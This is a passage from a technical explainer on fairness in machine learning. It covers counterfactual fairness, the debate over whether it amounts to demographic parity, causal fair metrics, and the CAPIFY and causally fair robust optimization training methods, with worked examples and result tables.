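Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition that covers indirect effects as well. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other features, U the background variables and Ŷ the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record x, every value a of the attribute, every alternative value a′ and every possible prediction y,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

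The subscript A←a′ means that the attribute is set to a′ in the causal model, and any features it affects change accordingly. Both sides condition on the person's actual record and actual attribute. The left side is the distribution of the prediction for that person, and the right side is the distribution of the prediction for their counterfactual twin.

A weaker rule would require only that the average prediction stay the same if everyone's attribute changed. Kusner and colleagues reject this because it would allow a predictor to discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half.

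A lemma in "Counterfactual Fairness" gives a simple way to satisfy the definition. Any predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute, which are variables that the attribute does not affect, directly or through other variables. A person and their counterfactual twin have the same values for all of these variables, so they receive the same prediction. Background variables are always non-descendants.

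Company B's hiring score is counterfactually fair because it depends only on preparation and chance, while company A's is not, because changing a candidate's sex would change the score. In this example, counterfactual fairness agrees with the direct effects and disagrees with the Lipschitz condition under |z − z′|.

The earlier car insurance example shows that a fair predictor may still need the protected attribute as an input. A price based only on the preference for red cars, X, differs between a driver and their counterfactual twin, because changing race changes X. An insurer that also uses race, A, can base the price on aggressiveness, X − A, which is the same for both. Both inputs are descendants of A (counting A as its own descendant), but subtracting A removes the effect of race on X.

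Including the attribute does not always make a predictor counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues also imagine a city that predicts arrests to decide where to send police. Segregated housing means that race affects where people live, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. A minimal version is X = A + U, where X is the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, and Y = U + X, where Y is the arrest rate. A regression on X and A fits Y perfectly, but its prediction equals 2U + A, so changing a person's race changes their prediction by 1. A counterfactually fair predictor would use U alone.

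In practice U is usually uncertain, so Kusner and colleagues use a three-step algorithm. For each person in the training data, it draws several possible values of U from the distribution the causal model implies for that person's record. It then fits a predictor to those values and any observed non-descendants. For a new applicant, it averages its predictions over several possible values of U.

### Predicting law school grades

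Kusner and colleagues tested the approach on a survey by the Law School Admission Council, with records of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict each student's first-year average grade from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the LSAT entrance exam, and their race and sex. The researchers fitted each model to 80 per cent of the data and measured its error on the rest.

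"Counterfactual Fairness" assumes that race and sex affect all the academic measures, which leaves no observed non-descendants to use. It instead builds two predictors from background variables. Fair K assumes that a hidden quantity called knowledge, independent of race and sex, influences GPA, LSAT score and first-year grades. Fair Add, an additive noise model, predicts GPA and LSAT score from race and sex, then uses the amount by which each student did better or worse than predicted.

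| Model | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Unexplained parts of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were about 5 and 6 per cent larger than the full model's. Some of this loss of accuracy may be harmless, because the errors are measured against first-year grades that Kusner and colleagues consider biased, and a model that predicts the effects of bias well gets a better score.

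To check whether the full and unaware models were counterfactually fair, the researchers assumed that the knowledge model was true and used it to simulate students' records with their actual race and sex and with different ones. Changing race shifted the predictions of the full model and, to a lesser extent, the unaware one. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted knowledge model had only a weak link from sex to GPA and LSAT score. These results show how the predictors would behave if the knowledge model were correct, but they are not evidence that it is correct.

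### Whether counterfactual fairness is statistical parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal reasoning in counterfactual fairness adds very little to demographic parity (another name for statistical parity). If they are right, counterfactual fairness has the weaknesses of parity described earlier.

Rosenblatt and Witter prove that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies statistical parity. They assume that the background variables U are independent of the protected attribute, so U has the same distribution in each group. Because a counterfactually fair prediction would not change if the person's protected attribute were different, the predictions must also have the same distribution in each group.

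According to the other theorem, a "trivial" modification can make any predictor that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. The modification is to define the background variable as the predictor's output, then predict that variable. Parity makes the variable independent of the protected attribute, as a background variable should be. A person's background variable stays fixed when their attribute changes, so the prediction does too.

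Ricardo Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024). He objects that calling a number a background variable does not make it a cause. A predictor is counterfactually fair only if the causal model correctly describes how people's features would have changed.

Silva's counterexample uses normal distributions. Suppose exam scores average 50 in one group and 60 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10 in both, and a college rates each applicant by how many standard deviations their score is above their own group's average. The ratings have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. An applicant from the lower-scoring group with a score of 70 gets a rating of 2.

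The rating this applicant's twin would get depends on the correlation between the score a person would get as a member of one group and the score the same person would get as a member of the other. If the correlation is 1, the twin scores 80 and also gets a rating of 2, so the college's rule is counterfactually fair. If it is 0.5, the twin's expected score is 70 and expected rating is 1, so the rule is unfair. The data are identical in both cases, and even a randomized experiment could not reveal the correlation, because nobody takes the exam as a member of both groups.

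Silva acknowledges that parity can lead to counterfactual fairness under strong assumptions. If X = A + U, all the variables are normally distributed, and a person's U is the same whichever group they belong to, then any linear predictor that satisfies parity is a function of U alone. This result depends on the causal assumptions as well as on parity.

He also denies that counterfactual fairness always implies parity. It may not if a predictor uses a feature that is associated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. In the accountancy example, the firm could make its formula counterfactually fair by subtracting the one-point effect of sex from women's test scores and using W − S. This depends only on age and chance, neither of which sex affects in the model. Men would still get offers 72 per cent of the time, but women, because they are younger, would get them only 50 per cent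 of the time.

Counterfactual fairness does imply parity in some simpler models. Kusner and colleagues proved a version of this in their appendix, for predictors built from background variables that the record determines exactly. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for a model of sex, choice of department and admission, provided there is no confounding.

Much of the disagreement is about who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier result by Nilforoshan and colleagues that a predictor satisfying parity need not be counterfactually fair once someone has specified a model. Their own theorem covers the case where the designer starts with a predictor and is free to invent a model for it. Silva is right that this does not make the two definitions equivalent. But the theorem does show a practical danger, since a company that may write its own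 causal model can certify any parity-satisfying predictor as counterfactually fair. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still repeats the claim of equivalence as an established result.

Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law school experiment with two simple methods for achieving parity. One finds the percentile of each student's prediction within the student's own group, then replaces the prediction with the value at that percentile in the whole population. The other makes a similar adjustment using averages and standard deviations. The two methods had errors of 0.921 and 0.919, compared with 0.936 for the knowledge model and 0.908 for the additive one. Both methods and the knowledge model passed a statistical test for parity among four groups defined by race and sex, while the additive model clearly failed.

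The additive model's predictions would satisfy parity if its leftover terms were independent of race and sex. They do not satisfy it, which is evidence that the causal model is wrong. Parity can therefore serve as a partial check on a causal model, though passing it does not prove the model right.

Rosenblatt and Witter consider it an advantage that their simple methods preserve the order of students within each group, whereas the causal methods considerably rearranged a sample of 40 Black men. Silva replies that we should expect such differences, because the data predict first-year grades poorly and even an ordinary regression ranks students very differently from their actual grades.

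Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) connect the two definitions more precisely in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. They consider students with an underlying ability V, which is independent of sex and which the school can work out from a student's sex and record. The counterfactual keeps ability fixed but draws new values for chance events, such as a noisy neighbour who disrupts homework. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to statistical parity at every level of ability.

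Overall parity is a weaker condition than parity at each level of ability. Suppose half the men and half the women have high ability, and a school admits only the high-ability men and the low-ability women. This satisfies overall parity, since the school admits 50 per cent of each sex, but it violates parity at each level of ability, since the school admits every high-ability man and no high-ability woman.

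Generali Lince and colleagues derive the most accurate predictor that satisfies the stronger condition. It works like the percentile adjustment in Xu and Strohmer's college example, but is applied separately at each level of ability. When ability is continuous, the school must group students into narrow bands. Their bound on the remaining unfairness then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many students.

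### Twins and neighbours

Kusner and colleagues present their definition partly as a response to the lack of a specified similarity metric in individual fairness. They describe individual fairness as agnostic about similarity, which makes it general but provides no unified way to choose a metric.

Counterfactuals offer one way to decide who is similar. If a prediction depends only on certain variables, such as the background variables, two people with the same values of those variables can count as equals. In the earlier model of gender, education and income, a man's equal is then his counterfactual twin rather than the woman with the same record.

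However, *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) explains that individual fairness compares people with one another, whereas counterfactual fairness compares a person with a version of themselves who has a different protected attribute. Counterfactual fairness requires exactly equal predictions for the two versions, but it places no limit on how differently a predictor may treat two people who are nearly alike.

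Suppose a bank uses the same model and approves anyone whose talent for earning, U_I, is above zero. Two women have the same education, and their values of U_I are 0.01 and −0.01, so their incomes differ by only 0.02. The bank approves the first and rejects the second. Each woman gets the same decision as her male twin, so the rule is counterfactually fair. By the lemma, a rule that approves people when the second decimal place of U_I is even is also counterfactually fair. Silva accepts that a coin flip would qualify too, since the definition restricts only what information a predictor may use, and the predictor's quality is covered by other requirements.

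The Lipschitz condition limits how differently neighbours can be treated, but somebody has to supply the distances. Counterfactual fairness sets only the distance between twins, which is zero. *Causal Fair Metric* (2023) therefore requires a metric that is zero between twins and small when a person's other characteristics change slightly. Under such a metric, the bank would have to give the two women similar chances of a loan, and give each woman's male twin the same chance as her.

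## How a causal metric is defined and built

*Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, which Ehyaei and colleagues published in a journal in 2025, is a later version of *Causal Fair Metric*. It calls a similarity metric d a causal fair metric if it meets two requirements:

- d is zero between a person and each of their counterfactual twins, and between no other people;
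- the distance between a person and a slightly altered version of that person varies continuously with the alteration, so it shrinks to zero as the alteration does.

An alteration here means adding a small amount to any background variable except that of the protected attribute. The structural equations then determine how the other variables change. In the model of gender, education and income, a little more talent for education raises education, which in turn raises income.

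The second requirement excludes the fingerprint metric that Räz described, which puts any two different people at distance 1. Under that metric, a person would be at distance 1 from a version of themselves with a millionth of a unit more talent.

Ehyaei and colleagues restated the definition in their paper on Wasserstein optimization, but there they require only that twins be at distance zero, and other pairs may be too. If a lender's data include musical taste, the stricter version requires a positive distance between two people who differ only in the background variable for taste, whereas the looser version lets the lender ignore taste. The looser version also allows a metric that puts everybody at distance zero, which would force the lender to treat everyone alike.

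### From a record to a distance

Building such a metric requires the structural equations and a record that determines each background value exactly. Take the man with G = 1, E = 1 and I = 1.

1. Recover the background variables. As before, subtraction gives U_E = 0 and U_I = −2.
2. Keep the protected attribute as observed, and replace every other feature with its background variable. The man becomes (G, U_E, U_I) = (1, 0, −2).
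3. Drop the protected attribute, which leaves (0, −2).
4. Measure distance on what remains.

The lists in step 2 make up what Ehyaei and colleagues call the semi-latent space, since they mix an observed variable with latent (unobserved) ones. For step 4, the simplest choice is the sum of absolute differences:

d(v, v′) = |U_E − U_E′| + |U_I − U_I′|.

The table compares this with the same sum taken directly on education and income, |E − E′| + |I − I′|.

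| Compared with the man | E, I | U_E, U_I | Distance on E and I | Distance on U_E and U_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His counterfactual twin | 0, −2 | 0, −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Himself with 0.05 more talent for education | 1.05, 1.1 | 0.05, −2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| A woman with the same education and income | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 |

The first two rows come from Ehyaei and colleagues, who use them to argue that ordinary distances fail when features affect one another. In their example, people count as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. By the distance on education and income, the man is not similar to his twin, or even to a slightly more talented version of himself. The extra talent adds 0.05 to his education and 0.1 to his income, so the ordinary distance counts it three times.

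The second row is weaker evidence than the first because the distance on E and I meets the continuity requirement, shrinking to zero as the extra talent does. It fails to be a causal fair metric only because of the twins.

In the third row, the two metrics disagree in the opposite direction. The woman has the same record as the man but one more unit of each talent, so the causal distance between them is 2. The construction does not address the moral question of whether a bank may act on that difference.

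### Protected attributes with causes of their own

Gender has no causes in this model, so G and U_G are the same variable, and the semi-latent space is the space of all background variables. The two spaces differ when something else in the model affects the protected attribute.

Suppose half of all workers have hazardous jobs (H = 1) and half have safe ones (H = 0). Disability is D = H × U_D, where U_D is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so nobody in a safe job becomes disabled. The counterfactual twin of a worker in a safe job is a disabled worker in a safe job. An intervention can produce this twin by overriding the equation for D, but no value of U_D can, because 0 × U_D is always 0. The full background space therefore has no point for the twin, so a metric on that space can't give the distance between the worker and the twin.

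In the semi-latent space, the original worker has D = 0 and U_H = 0 and the twin has D = 1 and U_H = 0, so the distance between them is zero once D is dropped. Ehyaei and colleagues make the same point with an abstract model in which the protected attribute can be −1, 0 or 1, but takes the value −1 only when its cause does too. A metric for twins therefore has to cover some records that would never occur in the actual population.

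Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) introduced the semi-latent space in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*. They keep the protected attribute in the list but set the distance between any two of its values to zero, which has the same effect as dropping it. Their version also allows partial protection. For example, a designer could put married and cohabiting people at distance zero while keeping single people at some distance from both.

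### Why every causal fair metric has this form

The four steps might look like one recipe among many. Ehyaei and colleagues proved that any causal fair metric can be written as

d(v, v′) = d_X(u, u′),

where u and u′ are the background values left after step 3, and d_X is some measure of distance between them. Designers can therefore choose d_X, but they cannot let the protected attribute back in.

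The Wasserstein paper states the assumptions more carefully, for additive noise models. Any d of this form meets the looser definition if d_X is zero between identical lists and continuous for small changes. The converse, that every causal fair metric has this form, also needs the triangle inequality.

The proof of the converse is short. Let m be a man, m′ his twin and w anybody else. By the triangle inequality,

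d(m, w) ≤ d(m, m′) + d(m′, w) = d(m′, w),

because twins are at distance zero. Swapping m and m′ gives the opposite inequality, so m and m′ are equally far from w. The same argument applies to w and her twin. Distances can then depend only on what twins have in common, which is their background values. In the table, for instance, the woman with the man's record is 2 away from him and also 2 away from his twin.

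Without the triangle inequality, the distance function can still depend on gender. Suppose a designer uses the sum of absolute differences for two people of the same gender and doubles it for a man and a woman. Twins are still at distance zero and small alterations still produce small distances, so this function meets both requirements, although it has no representation of the form above. The doubling would not help a biased lender, though, because the man must get the same outcome as his twin, and the twin's outcome can differ from another woman's by no more than the undoubled distance. The man's outcome can therefore differ from the other woman's by no more than that same distance.

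If d_X comes from an inner product, as straight-line distance does, the metric becomes a Mahalanobis distance on the background variables. In a linear model, this resembles the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, who learned a sensitive direction from groups of comparable people and removed it. Here the direction comes from the model's equations. Being male adds 1 to education and 3 to income, so a step of (1, 1, 3) in gender, education and income adds no distance.

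That step includes gender, which avoids a problem with the earlier example of a sensitive direction, where two men who differed along the direction were at distance zero. Under the causal metric, two men who differ by 1 in education and 3 in income are 2 apart, because they have no difference in gender that could explain the gap between their records.

### A neighbourhood around each twin

The people within a given distance of someone form a ball around that person. Under a causal fair metric, this ball is a union of smaller balls, one around each of the person's twins. Everyone in a given smaller ball has the same value of the protected attribute.

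With a radius of 0.1, the man's neighbours include men whose talents differ from his by a total of at most 0.1. Their records form a thin parallelogram centred on E = 1 and I = 1, with corners at (1.1, 1.2), (1, 1.1), (0.9, 0.8) and (1, 0.9). It slants because talent for education raises both features. His other neighbours are women, whose records form a parallelogram of the same shape centred on his twin at E = 0 and I = −2. The woman with the same record as him is not one of his neighbours.

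Ehyaei and colleagues proved that a person and their counterfactual twins all have the same neighbourhood. As its radius shrinks to zero, only the person and their twins remain in it. If the protected attribute has five values, the neighbourhood consists of five balls. If the attribute is continuous, like age, the balls merge into a tube that runs through all the twins.

The balls have the same shape only because the model is linear. In one of the nonlinear models that Ehyaei and colleagues use for experiments, the protected attribute S is 0 or 1 and the features are

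X₁ = 2S + U₁ (since S² = S)

X₂ = S − X₁² + U₂.

A person with U₁ = 1 has X₁ = 1 if S = 0 and X₁ = 3 if S = 1. Adding 0.1 to U₁ lowers X₂ by 0.21 when S = 0 and by 0.61 when S = 1. The same small difference in background therefore produces almost three times as large a difference in X₂ when S = 1, so a fixed tolerance on the recorded features would be too loose for one group or too strict for the other.

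Categorical features, such as country of birth, need slightly more care because they cannot change by small amounts. Ehyaei and colleagues showed that if such a feature is not protected, a small enough ball contains no changes of category. For example, if the closest two countries are 0.5 apart, a ball of radius 0.1 around a person includes only people from the same country.

### Scores that satisfy the condition

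Suppose the bank scores applicants by adding education and income. The man scores 2 and his twin scores −2. The two are at distance zero, so this score violates the Lipschitz condition for any constant.

Substituting the structural equations shows where the gap comes from:

E + I = 4G + 3U_E + U_I.

Being male adds 4 points. Subtracting them gives

E + I − 4G = 3U_E + U_I,

which depends only on the two talents. The man and his twin now both score −2. For any two people, the scores differ by at most 3 times the sum of the absolute differences in U_E and U_I, so the new score satisfies the condition with a constant of 3.

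The woman with the same record as the man scores 2 on the new scale, 4 points above him. The condition permits this gap because their distance under the metric is 2, which makes the limit 3 × 2 = 6. It would also permit a smaller gap or none.

The corrected score uses gender as an input, as any sensible score in this model must. A bank that cannot see gender must give the man and the woman who shares his record the same score. To satisfy the condition, it must also give the man and his female twin the same score. The two women then get the same score, although the woman who shares his record has one more unit of each talent than his twin. A score that ignores gender and treats twins alike therefore cannot reward both talents.

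Some scores satisfy the condition without using gender. The score I − 3E equals U_I − U_E, so twins get the same result, but it penalizes applicants for their talent for education. More generally, a linear score aE + bI + cG treats twins alike only if a + 3b + c = 0. Ehyaei and colleagues derived the general form of this rule for linear classifiers, in which each feature's weight is multiplied by the effect of the protected attribute on that feature, and the products must sum to zero.

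They add that such a classifier relies only on variables that the protected attribute does not affect. As in the car insurance example, the protected attribute does not affect the corrected score as a whole, but it does affect inputs to that score.

### The relation to counterfactual fairness

Any classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under a causal fair metric is counterfactually fair, because counterfactual twins are at distance zero and so must receive identical outcomes.

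The reverse does not hold. The bank in the earlier example, which approves anyone with U_I above zero, treats twins alike, but it gives opposite decisions to the two women with almost equal talent, who are only 0.02 apart under the causal metric. Allowing this would require a constant of at least 50, and closer pairs on either side of zero would require larger ones, so no finite constant is enough. If the bank instead raised the chance of approval steadily from 0 at U_I = −0.5 to 1 at U_I = 0.5, it would satisfy both definitions, with a constant of 1.

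Ehyaei and colleagues prove the same point with a model in which the protected attribute affects nothing else. Any rule that ignores the attribute is then counterfactually fair, including one that accepts only people whose features add up to more than 5.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe equal treatment of counterfactual twins as a special case of the Lipschitz condition. If twins are at distance 0 and all other pairs are at distance 1, the condition under total variation requires only that twins have equal outcomes. This metric is not continuous, because even the smallest alteration moves a person to distance 1. Continuity is therefore what the definition adds to counterfactual fairness.

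The review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues also uses "counterfactual" in a different sense, to mean a counterpart who differs from the original person only in the protected attribute. For the man in the example, this is the woman with the same record, at a distance of 2 from him, and not his twin. Treating such pairs equally means ignoring gender, which is the policy that fails in the car insurance example.

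In the model of gender, education and income, the Lipschitz condition under the causal metric also guarantees equal approval rates for men and women. Talents have the same distribution in both groups, so the earthmover distance between the groups is zero.

This may not hold when the protected attribute has causes. In the disability example, all disabled workers have hazardous jobs, compared with a third of other workers. If the two kinds of job are at distance 1, the earthmover distance between the groups is 2/3. An insurer could accept only people with hazardous jobs without violating the Lipschitz condition. It would then accept every disabled worker and a third of the others.

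Putting twins at distance zero also builds a moral assumption of counterfactual fairness into the metric. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that counterfactual fairness treats every causal effect of the protected attribute on a prediction as illegitimate. The metric removes the effect of gender on income through education just as it removes the direct effect.

### Choosing distances on the background variables

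A causal model identifies each person's twins but does not determine d_X, which sets the distance between everyone else. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that domain experts will supply a distance for each background variable, and suggest combining these distances as the square root of the sum of their squares. The Wasserstein paper allows any norm, a measure of length that doubles when every difference doubles and obeys the triangle inequality.

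The choice of norm affects who counts as close to whom. The next table gives the man's distance from three other people under four norms. In the last row, the designer first converts every man's record to that of his female twin, then adds up the differences in education and income.

| Norm | Woman with the same record | Man with 1 more unit of U_E | Man with 2 more units of U_I |
|---|---|---|---|
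| Sum of absolute differences | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Straight-line distance | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest single difference | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Differences between converted records | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The man's twin is at distance zero in every row. But the man with more talent for education is closer to him than the man with more talent for earning in the first three rows, and farther away in the last.

Under the norm in the last row, the example's 0.05 units of extra talent again move the man 0.15, because they raise both his education and his income. That is too far to count as similar by the 0.1 standard, even though the norm gives a valid causal fair metric. Whether to count talent for education once or three times is therefore a choice about weights. A lender could reasonably argue for three, on the grounds that the extra income helps an applicant repay. With this norm, the score E + I − 4G satisfies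 the condition with a constant of 1 instead of 3.

A company that may choose the metric's weights can make almost any score satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Suppose it scores people by 100U_E + U_I, so that a small difference in talent for education outweighs most differences in talent for earning. If the metric also multiplies differences in U_E by 100, the score satisfies the condition with a constant of 1. Continuity does not prevent this, because it requires distances to shrink with the alteration, but not at any particular rate.

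A better causal model would not settle the scale, because the correct counterfactuals are compatible with many scales. In *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) studied models in which the values of a variable and its causes always determine its background value, a class that includes additive noise models. They showed that replacing a background variable with an invertible function of itself, and adjusting the equation to match, leaves every counterfactual unchanged.

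For example, let W be the cube of U_I, and rewrite the income equation as

I = G + 2E + ∛W.

Everyone keeps the same income and the same twin, but three people with U_I of 0, 1 and 2 now have W of 0, 1 and 8. The middle person, who was equally far from the other two, is now seven times as far from the third as from the first.

Chen and Du (2025) reach a similar conclusion for entire models in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*. Two models can imply the same answer to every counterfactual question while representing the background variables differently. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) likewise summarizes recent work as requiring models to share their background variables only "up to a compatible coordinate change". This is enough for finding twins, which doesn't require knowing the true scale of talent, but not for measuring how far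 apart two women are.

Additive noise models avoid the ambiguity by the convention of measuring each background variable in the units of its own feature. In the example, U_E is in units of education and U_I is in units of income. Adding the two differences treats one unit of each as equally important, just as the earlier hiring formula equated one level of education with four years of work. The equations for gender, education and income don't determine whether that weighting is right for a loan.

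## Training and auditing classifiers with causal comparisons

A lender that has chosen a causal fair metric still needs a classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under it. Comparing every pair of possible applicants is impractical, so researchers usually use adversarial training. For each person in the training data, they look for the similar person on whom the classifier makes the largest error, and adjust the classifier to reduce that error. Computer scientists developed this technique to stop tiny changes to an input, such as a few altered pixels in a photograph, from changing a classifier's answer. The causal version uses the causal metric to determine which records are close together.

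### The CAPIFY regularizer

Ehyaei and colleagues set out the causal version in the paper that introduced the semi-latent space. They look for the classifier h that minimizes the average, over the training data, of

max ℓ(h(w), y), taken over all records w with d(v, w) ≤ Δ.

Here v is a person's record, y is the outcome, such as whether they repaid a loan, and ℓ is a loss that grows as the prediction gets further from y. Under a causal fair metric, the records within a small distance Δ of v form a ball around each of the person's counterfactual twins. Ordinary adversarial training searches only the ball around v.

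Searching all these balls at every step of training is slow. CAPIFY, the method that Ehyaei and colleagues recommend, replaces the maximum with an expression based on an upper bound, which is easier to compute:

ℓ(h(v), y) + μ₁ max ℓ(h(v_s), y) + μ₂ γ(Δ, v) + μ₃ ‖∇f(v)‖.

The first term is the ordinary loss. The other three form a regularizer, a penalty that steers training away from unwanted classifiers. The weights μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ set its strength.

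- The maximum in the second term runs over the versions v_s of the person, one for each value s of the protected attribute. Suppose a man repaid his loan, and the classifier gave him a 90 per cent chance of repaying and his twin 30 per cent. Under the usual logarithmic loss, his own term is 0.11 and the twin term is 1.20. Giving both of them 80 per cent would lower the sum from 1.31 to 0.45.
- ‖∇f(v)‖ is the slope of the loss, or how fast it changes as the person's other background variables change. If the slope is steep, someone with slightly less talent could get a much worse prediction.
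- γ(Δ, v) corrects for curvature. The slope describes a straight line, and γ is the largest error that this straight-line approximation makes within distance Δ of the person.

The derivation requires the slope and curvature at every twin, but CAPIFY computes them only at the person's actual record. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that, like many penalty-based methods, CAPIFY does not guarantee an individually fair classifier.

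The twin term also assumes that the twin would have had the same outcome as the real person. In the model of gender, education and income, the man's twin earns 3 less than he does, so she might have defaulted on a loan that he repaid. CAPIFY still trains the classifier to predict that she would repay it.

### Unfair area

Ehyaei and colleagues measure the result by the unfair area, the proportion of people for whom at least one possible neighbour within distance Δ would get the opposite decision. At Δ = 0 the only neighbours are twins, so the unfair area is the proportion of people whose decision would change if their protected attribute changed.

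Suppose a bank approves anyone whose education and income add up to at least 2. The sum equals 4G + T, where G is 1 for a man and T = 3U_E + U_I combines the two talents. The bank approves men when T is at least −2 and women when T is at least 2, so the 47 per cent of people with T between −2 and 2 would get a different decision as the other sex. If distance is the sum of absolute differences in talent and Δ = 0.05, T can differ by up to 0.15 between neighbours. This widens the band at both ends and raises the unfair area to 50 per cent.

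If the bank instead approved everyone with T of at least 0, twins would always get the same decision. But 4 per cent of people would still have a neighbour on the other side of the threshold. In a population like this one, where talents vary continuously, any deterministic classifier that accepts some people and rejects others has an unfair area above zero for every positive Δ.

Ehyaei and colleagues also describe a remedy that reverses one kind of decision inside the band and needs no retraining. The bank could approve the women with T between −2 and 2, who make up 24 per cent of all applicants. Twins would then get the same decision, but people near the new threshold of −2 would still have neighbours who get the opposite one.

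The researchers compared CAPIFY with five other training methods on six datasets, repeating each run with 100 random seeds. Adult consists of American census records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants. Sex was the protected attribute in both. The other four datasets are artificial or partly artificial, with known structural equations. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then the unfair area at Δ = 0.05, both in per cent.

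| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Direct search of the causal balls | CAPIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80 / 21 | 80 / 22 | 80 / 23 | 78 / 7 |
| COMPAS | 68 / 21 | 68 / 18 | 67 / 14 | 63 / 6 |
| Independent features | 72 / 5 | 63 / 30 | 59 / 35 | 72 / 4 |
| Linear causal model | 68 / 44 | 59 / 90 | 59 / 90 | 62 / 19 |
| Loan applications | 85 / 35 | 81 / 27 | 67 / 26 | 70 / 22 |
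| Nonlinear causal model | 71 / 57 | 57 / 55 | 34 / 48 | 45 / 38 |

CAPIFY had the smallest unfair area on every dataset. On Adult, it reduced the unfair area by two thirds and lost only two percentage points of accuracy. The direct search did much worse, although it optimizes the original objective rather than an approximation. Ehyaei and colleagues attribute its poor accuracy to problems other researchers had reported with this kind of training.

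The two methods left out of the table did no better. One, a non-causal regularizer that also penalizes slope and curvature, had an unfair area of 23 per cent on Adult and 35 per cent on COMPAS. The other, by Ross and colleagues, is meant to make it easy for people the classifier rejects to gain approval, and it had an unfair area of 22 per cent on both datasets.

The gains on the artificial data are less impressive. With the nonlinear model, CAPIFY was right only 45 per cent of the time. Approving everyone and rejecting everyone both give an unfair area of zero, and one of them must be right at least half the time. A low unfair area is therefore informative only alongside good accuracy. The same is true of satisfying the Lipschitz condition, since rejecting everyone satisfies it.

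### Causally fair robust optimization

CAPIFY limits the change for each person to Δ, whereas distributionally robust optimization limits only the average change across the population. If that average limit is 0.05, an imagined opponent can move everybody by 0.05, or move one person in a hundred by 5 and leave the rest alone. The lender chooses the classifier with the smallest average loss after the opponent has made the most damaging change.

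In the Wasserstein paper, Ehyaei and colleagues measure these changes with a causal fair metric. Let P be the distribution of people in the training data. The ambiguity set, which contains every population the opponent may choose, is

{Q : W(P, Q) ≤ δ}.

In the simplest case, W is the earthmover distance with the causal metric as its ground metric. People are at distance zero from their twins, so the opponent can change anyone's gender without using up any of the limit. Changing a person's actual outcome counts as an infinite distance, so outcomes stay fixed, as they do in CAPIFY.

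The ambiguity set contains infinitely many populations, and no computer can try them all. Ehyaei and colleagues proved a duality theorem that reduces the search to a single number, λ, together with a separate problem for each person:

worst average loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + average of max [ ℓ(altered twin) − λ × size of alteration ] }.

The maximum is over all of a person's twins and all alterations to their other background variables. λ acts as a penalty on the opponent per unit of distance, so the opponent makes large alterations when λ is small and none when it is large. The best value of λ makes the total equal to the worst loss within the limit. Earlier proofs of such theorems did not apply here because they assumed that only identical records are at distance zero.

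Suppose the training data contain only the man with E = 1 and I = 1, and a lender predicts an outcome from the score E + I. His score and actual outcome are both 2, so the ordinary loss, measured as absolute error, is zero. His twin scores −2, so her loss against his outcome is 4. Reducing her talent for education by 0.1 lowers her score by another 0.3, so with δ = 0.1 the worst loss is 4.3. The dual formula gives the same answer. If λ is below 3, the opponent can increase the total without limit by moving further, and if λ is at least 3, the total is 4 + 0.1λ, which is smallest at λ = 3.

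For linear causal models and linear scores, Ehyaei and colleagues found a closed form that removes the search altogether:

worst average loss = average of each person's largest loss over their twins + δ × L × ‖w‖.

The person's own loss is among those compared to find the largest. L is the steepest slope of the loss function, and w lists the score's weights on every background variable except the protected attribute's. In the example, w is (3, 1). If the metric adds up absolute differences, the appropriate norm is the larger of these weights, so the formula gives 4 + 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 4.3. The twin part penalizes scores that depend on gender, and the norm penalizes scores that react strongly to small differences in talent.

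The formula assumes that the protected attribute has a limited range. Without this limit, the score would have to treat all twins exactly alike, because otherwise some twins could have arbitrarily large losses. The result covers several common loss functions, including the hinge loss used in support vector machines. For nonlinear causal models, there is an approximation whose error shrinks in proportion to δ².

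The tests of the method used logistic regression, 100 seeds and the same measures as before. The cells show accuracy and the unfair area at Δ = 0.05, in per cent.

| Training method | Adult | COMPAS | Linear causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79 / 5 | 68 / 26 | 69 / 40 |
| Adversarial training | 79 / 6 | 67 / 20 | 67 / 20 |
| Ross and colleagues | 78 / 6 | 67 / 33 | 69 / 44 |
| Causally fair robust optimization | 73 / 4 | 66 / 5 | 66 / 4 |

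The improvement is large on COMPAS and the artificial data, though accuracy falls by two or three points. On Adult, where there was little unfairness to remove, the method lowered the unfair area by one percentage point and accuracy by six. About 76 per cent of people in the full Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less. If the processed version keeps that proportion, predicting a low income for everybody would be more accurate and, by this measure, fairer.

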